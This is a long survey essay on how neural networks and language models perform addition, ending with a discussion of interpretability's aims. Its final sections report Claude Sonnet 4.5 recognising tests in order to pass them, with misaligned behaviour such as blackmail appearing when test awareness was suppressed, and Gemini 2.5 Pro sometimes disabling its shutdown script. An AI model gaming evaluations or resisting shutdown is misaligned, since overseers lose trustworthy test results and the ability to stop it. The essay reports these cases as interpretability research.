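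The linear half does affect the trained network's logits, because the network's neurons also contain weaker waves at twice their main frequency. These waves pass through the linear half and add a multiple of −cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c) to the logits, which is the formula for Zhong and colleagues' accompanying pizzas. The table shows how well each formula fits with and without this contribution.

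| Part of the logits | Variance explained by the Pizza formula | Variance explained by the Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| From the absolute value only | 99% | 85% |
| All | 86% | 98% |

The integral describes the larger part of the computation very well, but the smaller part changes which formula fits the total. Anyone who had seen only the 98% would probably have concluded that this network multiplies sines and cosines like a Clock, but its constant attention doesn't multiply them.

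Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. Among the 100, the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the combinations of network and frequency. The integral therefore describes most of these networks, but not all. It also assumes that the neurons receive only the midpoint, so it doesn't directly explain the ReLU layer of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where attention multiplies some of the waves first.

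### Judging an explanation by a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of testing an explanation with a guaranteed limit. Running a network on every input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Someone who does understand it should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with far less computation. The test therefore scores an explanation on how short a proof it allows and how close the proven accuracy comes to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* treats this as a test for explanations found by any other method, because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

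Gross and colleagues tried the idea on a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without ReLU neurons, and these networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy whatever they attend to. The table shows what four of the 102 proof methods guaranteed, averaged over the networks.

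| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern to group the smaller numbers | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic refinement | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second method cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on the fact that if these transformers answer certain simpler inputs correctly, they must also answer the original input correctly. Shorter proofs lose more. A proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that most reduce the network's accuracy, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

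Variance explained and ordinary ablation are easier tests to pass. Variance explained gives large quantities more weight than small ones, whether or not they determine the answer. In Chughtai and colleagues' network for permutations, for example, terms that explained little of the variance were essential. A wrong formula can also share most of its variance with the right one, as the Clock and Pizza formulas do. Ablation measures how much the network's performance depends on a part, but the result varies with what the researcher puts in that part's place. It also measures average performance, so a part that matters for only a few inputs may look unnecessary. And it can show that certain waves are essential without showing how the neurons produce them.

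A wrong explanation can't inflate the accuracy that a proof guarantees, but a low guarantee may mean either that the explanation is wrong or only that the proof is poorly constructed. The proofs in the last two rows of the table rely on the same explanation of the network and take about the same amount of computation, yet a single step of algebra doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

Small approximation errors can also make a proof useless. Four matrices multiplied together determine how much attention these transformers give each number, and a very simple matrix approximates their product well. When Gross and colleagues approximated the four matrices separately, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. They suspect that there is often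 no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in a real network, in which case some correct explanations of how a network works can't be turned into short proofs.

For modular addition, Yip and colleagues leave a bound on the whole network to future work. It would have to include the terms they neglect, such as the linear half of ReLU and the skip connection. Wu and colleagues proved accuracies for entire networks, but those networks were trained on permutations, and the explanation failed for nearly half of the networks. In all these cases, running every input is still quick, so the length of the proof matters as a measure of understanding. It would matter in practice only if there were too many inputs to run.

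### A claim of a full interpretation

He and colleagues claim a "full mechanistic interpretation" of their two-layer network without attention. They explain more than Nanda and colleagues do, but of a simpler network. They describe the individual neurons and the majority voting among phases and frequencies, and they give a formula for every logit. They also offer a theory of how each neuron comes to have one frequency.

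The formula with false peaks at 2a and 2b assumes squared activations instead of ReLU, along with other conditions that the trained network can't fully meet. For example, 512 neurons don't divide evenly among 11 frequencies. The theorem as stated gives no bound on the error for a network that meets its conditions only approximately. Yip and colleagues calculate such a bound for their own network, but it is loose.

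To connect the two activations, He and colleagues cite an experiment in which they swapped activation functions. The loss stayed below 0.0005 with either the absolute value or squares, but was 0.051 with eighth powers. This result is only weak evidence for the formula, because two networks can give the same answers with different logits, and ReLU produces lower false peaks than the formula predicts. Yip and colleagues' integral supplies the missing calculation for ReLU, so the two papers together explain this network better than either does alone.

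The training data also limits the claim, since He and colleagues mostly trained on the full table. This probably doesn't weaken their description of the finished network much, because Gromov and Swaroop found the same phase rule in networks trained on part of the table. The mathematical account of training by He and colleagues is less complete, covering only the early stage, when the weights are still small. Their explanation of grokking rests mainly on watching the weights of one run. "Full" fairly describes their account of how an idealized version of the finished network adds, but they haven't explained everything in the trained network.

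### What researchers still call unexplained

McCracken and colleagues list several open questions in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. One is how many neurons a network needs for each frequency. Their theorem on the number of frequencies implies only that it needs at least one neuron for each, and they think a full understanding of the task requires a better answer.

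Constructed networks partly show how many neurons each frequency needs. With squared activations and shared phases, three neurons at 0, 60 and 120 degrees cancel every unwanted wave except those that cause the false peaks. With ReLU, Swaroop's handmade networks from 2026 needed about eight neurons per frequency to get nearly every answer right, but they used all 48 frequencies. A transformer with five frequencies has fewer waves to average over, so it may need cleaner ones. These results show how many neurons are enough in particular cases, but they don't establish a minimum for ReLU or predict how many neurons training will assign to a frequency.

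The drop in the number of frequencies after adding an embedding or a layer is also unexplained. McCracken and colleagues ask whether training proceeds differently in these networks or whether the networks learn something that everyone has missed. The 2026 analysis by He and colleagues doesn't settle this because it covers networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, where the drop doesn't occur.

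It is also unclear why describing the neurons after the first layer often requires waves in a + b in deeper transformers, unlike in networks without attention. With the best training settings, waves in a and b alone were the best fit for nearly all second-layer neurons in a two-layer transformer, but few settings had this result. McCracken and colleagues say that transformers "backpropagate the form of the logits" more than other networks do, which describes the pattern without explaining it. A first layer of ReLU neurons can already produce waves in a + b for the second layer to use, but this is equally true without attention, so it doesn't explain the difference between the architectures.

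In the same experiments, some neurons didn't fit the usual formula, even in networks with one layer. Narrow networks had noticeable secondary frequencies, which faded as width increased. In very wide networks, a few neurons learned waves with frequencies halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3½ turns around the circle. Such a wave doesn't return to its starting value after p steps, so the Fourier transform spreads it over many frequencies. The theories of Gromov and of Morwani and colleagues allow only whole-number frequencies, so they don't cover these neurons.

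Non-circular embeddings may be the largest remaining gap, at least by the number of networks affected, since most of Zhong et al.'s successful transformers failed their test for circles. Neither they nor McCracken et al. established why. The main experiments in He et al. can't explain it either, because networks with one-hot inputs have no trained embedding to examine. Researchers could check whether rotating the failed networks' components separates them into pure waves. If it does, most of these networks are ordinary Clocks and Pizzas that the test misclassified; otherwise, the known algorithms may cover only a minority of the transformers that learned the task.

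## Do language models add in the same way?

Language models learn to add mostly as a by-product of predicting text, and the sums in that text don't wrap around at p. Researchers have also found waves inside several language models. Showing that the models use these waves to add angles is harder, because a language model has far more parts than a one-layer transformer and uses numbers for many other purposes.

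### What changes without a modulus

A wave with a period of 10 can supply the last digit of an ordinary sum but not its size, because the wave has the same value at 98, 108 and 118. People solve this problem by carrying. In 36 + 59, the digits 6 and 9 make 15, so they write 5 and carry the 1 to the tens column.

A network doesn't have to carry digits if it can roughly estimate the sum. Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so the last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 identify the answer. The table shows this for 15 + 93 = 108. Each wave scores a candidate by the cosine of its distance from 108.

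| Candidate | 98 | 103 | 107 | 108 | 109 | 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 2, 5 and 10 together | 3.00 | −1.00 | 0.12 | 3.00 | 0.12 | 3.00 |
| Period 100 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| All four | 3.81 | −0.05 | 1.12 | 4.00 | 1.12 | 3.81 |

The fast waves leave a tie between 98, 108 and 118, and the slow wave breaks it. The slow wave only has to peak closer to 108 than to 98 or 118. If it peaks at 105, the network still answers 108, but if it peaks at 102, the network answers 98. A fault in the slow part therefore tends to produce errors that are multiples of 10, while a fault in the fast part produces small errors. All four waves repeat after 100 numbers, so a network needs something besides these waves to distinguish 8 from 108.

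Language models receive text split into pieces called tokens. GPT-2-XL has a single token for every number up to 520, and Llama 3.1 8B has one for every number up to 999. Within those limits, each model receives a number as one symbol, as the small networks do. Other models, such as Gemma 2 9B, receive each digit separately and have to combine them.

### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of wave in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They had first trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in words, and it then got 99.74% of withheld sums right.

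Each layer has attention and a set of neurons, and both add their output to a running representation. The researchers converted these outputs into logits to see which answers each part made more likely. Some parts gave higher logits to all numbers near the right answer. Others gave higher logits to every number with the same remainder as the answer after division by a number such as 2. For example, when the answer was 108, the neurons in layer 33 gave higher logits to even numbers. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

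They then removed either the fast waves, with periods up to about 10, or the slower ones from the outputs of all layers.

| Waves removed | From attention | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the neurons' slow waves, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was usually right. Without the fast waves from attention, most errors were smaller than 6. These are the kinds of errors expected if the model combines a rough estimate with exact remainders, so they are good evidence that it does.

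Zhou and colleagues attribute the estimate mainly to the neurons and the remainders mainly to attention. The accuracies support the first claim better than the second. Removing the fast waves from both the neurons and attention lowered accuracy much more than removing them from attention alone, so the neurons must supply some of the information about remainders.

GPT-2-XL learned these waves from the text it was originally trained on. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights on the sums alone, it reached 94.4% accuracy and developed no strong fast waves. Its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% this way. But with fixed number embeddings from the text-trained model, it got every withheld sum right with all five random seeds.

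In modular addition, by contrast, networks develop waves from training on the sums themselves. The difference makes sense because ordinary sums don't wrap around, so a network can represent the numbers along a line. Waves with periods such as 2 and 10 are still useful for predicting text, since people write numbers in base 10 and often care whether they are even.

The waves can appear without further training on sums. GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models that received only four worked examples in the prompt, had similar waves in their outputs. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's. The figures were 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% for PaLM-2, but the researchers couldn't look inside these three models. Those models' errors are weak evidence for waves, because a mistake in carrying also gives an answer that is off by 10.

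### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a specific shape for the representation of numbers. A helix is the path of a point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line, like a spiral staircase. Their generalized helix has four circles that share one line. It describes the number a with nine quantities, which are a itself and

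$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. Most of the detailed analysis is of GPT-J.

They used activation patching to check whether GPT-J uses the helix. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's representation with one for a, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The replacement can be approximate, so they compared the helix with the real representation, with its nine strongest principal components and with a polynomial in a. The table shows the largest rise at any layer for each.

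| Task | Real representation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| 1.5 × a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real representation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come just from having nine adjustable quantities. But for x − a = 0, where the model only has to repeat a, the helix recovers 68%, so GPT-J's representation of a number contains useful information that the helix leaves out.

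Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. At some layers, patching in the nine quantities for a + b worked better than patching in 27 principal components.

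Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, the step that would identify a Clock, but they couldn't isolate this computation. A Pizza would also produce waves in a + b, with strengths that depend on a − b. They fitted formulas to the neurons' inputs using only terms in a, b and a + b, so these formulas don't show which algorithm the model uses. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods that these models combine.

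### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already reached a different conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B perform the four basic arithmetic operations. They argue that these models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a stored answer to every problem.

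In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to achieve most of the model's performance on arithmetic. The researchers recorded when each of these neurons was active and which answers' logits it raised. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others were active when a number was even or lay within a certain range. The researchers assigned 91% of the important neurons to one or more such rules, using an automatic test that required an overlap of at least 60% between a neuron's activity and a rule.

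Accuracy started at about 95%. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29% on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero partly because several rules support each answer. When the researchers instead removed neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem, the model failed much more often than when they removed the same number of neurons from other rules.

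The rules also developed gradually. Rule-based neurons were essential in every saved version of Pythia-6.9B that was examined, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. There was no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike in grokking, where one solution overtakes another late in training.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using a mixture of rough and exact rules. A second network, trained to imitate the model's neurons with parts that are easier to interpret, shows two main paths for 36 + 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to favour answers that end in 5, and together the two paths give 95.

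Suppressing the part that detects the 6 changes the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 for the last digit and kept the original tens digit. But suppressing the part that detects the 9 gives 91, even though 6 + 6 would end in 2. The model's own explanation is the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match either path.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The accounts agree about much of what the neurons do. A neuron that receives a wave of period 2 in a can be active only when a is even, and one that receives a wave of period 10 in a + b can be active only when a + b ends in certain digits. Both patterns would count as heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted lines and waves to the inputs of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons, and the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

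Waves explain some rules better than others. A wave of period 100 that is high for results between 150 and 180 is also high between 50 and 80, so a neuron that responds only to the first range needs another input, such as the helix's linear part. Claude 3.5 Haiku has parts that respond more strongly to numbers beginning with certain digits, a pattern that a few waves don't describe well. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. That seems right for arithmetic as a whole, since the helix worked less well for multiplication and division.

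Narrow rules can also be part of an exact algorithm. Suppose a neuron adds a contribution f(a) to a contribution g(b) and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

$$f(1)+g(4)+f(2)+g(3) > 0.$$

Regrouping the terms shows that at least one of f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4) must also be positive. The neuron is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect only the sums that equal 5. In a layer that receives a and b this way, every neuron implements an imperfect rule, even if the whole network adds perfectly. In Gromov's network, the phase rule and the spread of phases make these imperfections cancel.

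The disagreement is therefore about how the neurons work together. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't show that the phases of GPT-J's neurons make their errors cancel. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations don't rule out this cancellation, because removing the neurons that respond to a sum would also damage a network like Gromov's. Measuring the input and output phases of neurons with the same period would be a better test. GPT-J gets nearly a fifth of its sums wrong, so any cancellation must be incomplete.

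The findings about attention also conflict. The experiments on GPT-2-XL suggest that attention supplies most of the information about remainders, whereas the other two studies find that it mainly moves information to the neurons. Late attention heads may explain part of this difference. In GPT-J, a few of them pass on the helix for a + b after the neurons have produced it. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, its attention outputs would contain fast waves that attention didn't compute.

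Newer models have superseded all the language models in these studies, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The internal experiments on GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama used only numbers that fit into one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark, as well as Nikankin and colleagues, warn that models may add differently if they receive each digit as a separate token.

### Addition inside a larger task

A language model often has to find the numbers before it can add them. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies both steps in a small transformer with two attention layers and one layer of 512 neurons. The network reads assignments such as c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, followed by a sum such as b + 19, and gives the answer modulo 59. The researchers withheld about 30% of the number pairs in every form, and never put certain variables in the first or second position of a training sum.

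The trained network scored 99.4% on withheld pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions. Its second attention layer finds the numbers to add, whether they appear in the sum itself or in an assignment, so the neurons receive almost the same input in both cases. When Exoo and colleagues ran the adding part separately on all pairs of numbers, it got 99.94% right.

The network learned to add plain numbers first, within about 5,000 steps. Accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply soon afterwards, when attention began to find the assigned values. The last improvement came at around step 15,000, when the network learned to handle the variable b in the second position, where it had never appeared in training.

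The adding part closely resembles the networks trained on addition alone. The input of neuron 70, which Exoo and colleagues plot as an example, almost exactly matches Gromov's formula for frequency 11. This comparison covers one neuron from one training run. It includes only the neuron's input, so it doesn't test the phase rule.

The separate test of the adding part also suggests that the two input phases are equal. In that test, the network applies the same transformation to a and b and adds the results, so each neuron receives only the midpoint, as in the Pizza algorithm, unlike the neurons in Gromov's handwritten network.

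## Was modular addition too easy a test, and what did interpretability learn from it?

Exoo and colleagues could recognize the adding part of their network because other researchers had already worked out how smaller networks add. Nanda and colleagues had used that knowledge to investigate what was happening inside their transformer during the thousands of epochs before it grokked, when its accuracy on withheld sums barely changed.

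Large models sometimes acquire abilities abruptly, including unwelcome ones such as reward hacking, where a model scores well in ways its designers didn't intend. With such jumps in mind, Nanda and colleagues used modular addition to look for progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a jump and have a causal link to it.

### Watching a network grok

They defined two such measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, using the five key frequencies of the finished network. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at those frequencies. It is low when these waves are enough to give the right answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing only the key frequencies. It is low when the network can reproduce its training answers without the waves, presumably because it has memorized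 those answers.

Excluded loss works only if memorized answers survive the removal of five frequencies. Suppose a network only stored answers, raising one logit for each training pair. About 34 of the 3,830 training pairs share each answer, so the stored logits contain a little of every wave in a + b, and removing those five frequencies would lower them by only about 3%. A network that computed its answers only by adding angles at those frequencies would perform at chance after the removal.

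The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on withheld sums | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The ordinary loss curves are flat during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, but the rise in excluded loss means that the network's training answers increasingly depend on the waves. The sum of the squared weights falls during this phase, so Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives the change. In the cleanup phase, the weights shrink sharply and the network loses its memorized answers. Its performance on withheld sums suddenly improves only in this phase, after it has already learned to add. Swaroop's rebuilt networks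 and the separate output layers of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan support this order, since both methods recovered useful features from networks that still got withheld sums wrong.

Grokking also depended on the kind of regularization. An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight instead of its square, never led to grokking at any of the three strengths they tried. They speculate that this penalty favours using few neurons, while adding with waves requires many.

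They also trained a transformer on ordinary addition of five-digit numbers. When every step used fresh random sums, the training and test losses fell together. The total loss had several small bumps, each caused by the network suddenly learning one digit of the answer. When the network had only 700 training sums, it grokked. This suggests that the sudden improvement and the long delay have different causes, and that the delay requires limited data.

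The measures are useful for explaining a jump that has already happened, but they didn't give Nanda and colleagues a way to predict when a network would grok. The researchers write that they "lack a general notion of criticality" that would let them do so. A more basic obstacle is that both measures require the key frequencies of the finished network, which differ between random seeds, so one can calculate the measures for early epochs only after training has gone far enough to reveal those frequencies.

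### The case against the task

Nanda and colleagues pointed out that their network solved a simple task with a single circuit and that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, turned similar observations into a criticism of the field in a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Casper thought the analysis of the modular addition network left little room for doubt, but he questioned how much it mattered.

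Casper thinks the hard part of explaining a network is finding the right hypothesis, which amounts to writing a program that matches what the network does. On a toy task, a person can do this by hand. But people use neural networks for problems where no one can write the program, so success on toy tasks is weak evidence about those problems. He also wanted researchers to judge interpretability tools by what an engineer could do with them. One of his own tests was whether they help people find Trojans, hidden flaws deliberately planted in a network.

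Casper's argument needs one correction, because the hypothesis that the network used sine and cosine waves was not trivial to find. Researchers knew the rule for modular addition, but Nanda did not know in advance how the network would compute it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they describe the Fourier strategy as something researchers understood "only in retrospect".

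The algorithm was still much easier to find than one in a language model would be, because mathematicians had worked out the right tools long ago. Once Lieberum had seen periodic patterns in the network, the Fourier transform was the obvious next step. Even for multiplication, where the waves appear only after one reorders the numbers, the right order is known from number theory. There is no comparable textbook method for analyzing how a model represents, say, a person's intentions.

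The network's neurons were also unusually tidy. The transformer has 512 neurons to compute just ten waves, so none has to serve several unrelated purposes. Neurons in large models routinely do, because these models represent many more features than they have neurons. This is known as superposition, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 statement by the company's mechanistic interpretability team, lists it among the main obstacles to reverse-engineering a large model.

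Another obstacle on that list is self-repair, where the rest of a model compensates for a part that a researcher has removed, which makes the part look unimportant. A mild version occurs even in modular addition. Removing any one key frequency from Rangamani's recurrent network did little harm, so someone who tested the frequencies one at a time might have concluded that none mattered.

Sharkey and colleagues warn about "streetlight interpretability", named after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. They also discuss modular addition as a possible model organism, a simple system that many researchers study in depth, as biologists study fruit flies, and the risks of relying on one. The co-authors include Casper, as well as Nanda, Chughtai and Tegmark, who all worked on the modular addition networks, so concern about the choice of tasks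 also comes from people who studied them.

### What an easy test can show

A method that gives the wrong answer on an easy task probably can't be trusted on a hard one, though one that works on an easy task may still fail on a hard one. Modular addition and related tasks have exposed several methods that give wrong answers. The matrix account of permutations passed several kinds of test before later work overturned it, and the Clock formula closely fitted a network that used the Pizza algorithm. Researchers could recognize these mistakes, which might have gone unnoticed in a language model, because they could check every input and write down the competing algorithms exactly.

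The task's history also makes it hard to call too easy. Nanda and Lieberum published their analysis in 2022, researchers discovered the Pizza algorithm a year later, and corrections were still appearing in 2026. Casper's confidence in the original analysis was reasonable for the one network it described, but would not have been justified for transformers that add in general.

However, this reply also supports the critics. If several research groups spent four years on a one-layer network whose inputs can all be listed, the same approach has little chance of keeping up with models that companies replace every few months. Nanda and colleagues said in 2023 that the analysis would have to be automated before it could scale.

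They also described a less demanding approach, in which researchers fully explain small networks and use the results to recognize fragments of larger ones. This has worked to some extent. Researchers looked for waves in language models partly because small networks had them, and found them. Work on small networks led to a good hypothesis but couldn't confirm it, and researchers still disagree about whether language models use the waves to add angles.

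### Generalizing from one network to another

If different networks learn the same solution, explaining one makes the next easier to explain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say the discovery of the Pizza was influential because it suggested that networks can learn different solutions and that finding circuits in larger models could be much harder than expected. Their own work leads them to regard the Clock and the Pizza as the same mechanism, so they conclude that interpretability "may be less brittle than feared".

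The general form of the solution carries over from one network to another, so someone who opens a new network trained on modular addition should look for a few frequencies and for scores that peak at a + b. The specific frequencies can differ, however. Removing frequency 14 would damage the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues but probably do nothing to one trained from a different seed. The shared form is therefore less reassuring to an auditor who needs such details to know what a particular model will do.

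A single network can also misrepresent others trained in the same way. The explanations by Wu and colleagues and by Nguyen each failed for some networks that differed from the rest only in their random seed. Either team would have missed this variation if it had analyzed only a single typical network. Training dozens of copies is practical for small networks but not for a frontier model. However, an auditor of a frontier model can study the same model that people use, and then needs to find out whether the findings still hold for new inputs and for the next version.

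The most useful lesson may be to choose tests that distinguish between possible explanations. Most of the evidence that misled researchers fit their explanation but also fit another they hadn't considered, so more evidence of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Tests that could separate the explanations did help. For example, isolating a single circle distinguishes a Pizza from a Clock. Such a test is easy to run, but someone has to think of the alternative explanation first.

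### Is full reverse-engineering still the aim?

Nanda, who now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer expects to reverse-engineer large models completely. In a July 2025 interview, he told the podcast host Wiblin he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect, for example, whether a request is harmful. He argued for a portfolio of such methods, each of which adds some confidence that a system is safe. Wiblin suggested in his summary that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would already help considerably if other techniques fill the gaps.

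Google DeepMind made the change official a few months later. The team wrote that it and others had made disappointing progress towards complete reverse-engineering, and called the goal "one bet among several". It wants to judge such work by whether it helps with a concrete task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, but it didn't say the work should stop. Nanda (2025) presented the same argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

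The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, ideally each with a clear meaning. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress largely by how closely they reproduced the activations. It found this measure hard to interpret because no one knew how much error was acceptable. It learned more from testing predictions that could turn out wrong. For instance, it expected classifiers built on the dictionary entries to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't.

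The small networks could have taught the same lesson, because the size of an error in them didn't show whether the missing part mattered.

Google DeepMind now holds projects on toy models to a higher standard than projects on current models, because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The modular addition work would get a mixed result by the team's present criteria. Its predictions, such as which frequencies the network needs, could have been wrong, but they held up. It would be harder to show how the findings help make advanced AI safe.

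These criteria depend on the team's goals. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and it gives special weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five years. Someone who mainly wants to understand how neural networks compute has less reason to stop studying small ones, and the team acknowledges that parts of its framework matter less for that purpose.

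Others disagree with the team from opposite sides. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep causal theories of models, comparing a field without them to epidemiology without genetics, though it too urges researchers to work on problems that matter, not only toy ones. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* rejects the whole approach and claims that none of its findings "have stood the test of time". That claim is too sweeping, because the finding that these networks add with waves at a few frequencies has survived four years of attempts to refine it, and anyone can check it on the public weights. But the networks have no practical use, so the finding does little to answer the complaint that the field hasn't produced useful tools.

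Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) said that interpretability researchers had given up on finding one true technique, and that the field was becoming exciting again with a larger and more confusing collection of methods.

### What a study of a frontier model explains

Google DeepMind's main example of the newer style is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model in late 2025, by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing the model, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team used the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.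 Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this much simpler method.

The study explains far less of its model than Nanda and colleagues explained of theirs. It identifies one direction in the activations and reports what happens when researchers subtract it. It doesn't explain how the model recognizes a test, or how recognizing one changes what the model does. But Anthropic needed to know only whether it could trust a score of 0%, and the study was enough to show that it couldn't.

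For some questions, researchers don't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Google DeepMind's team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. The model always complied once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing its task.

Subtracting a direction in the Sonnet experiment might cause misaligned behaviour as a side effect, rather than by stopping the model from recognizing the test. Google DeepMind calls ruling this out "a core difficulty" of such experiments. It also reports that subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the misaligned behaviours. So the fact that the model stops mentioning tests doesn't show which explanation is right. In modular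 addition, researchers could resolve a question like this by writing down both algorithms and comparing them on every input, but for Sonnet 4.5 they have neither the algorithms nor a list of all the inputs.
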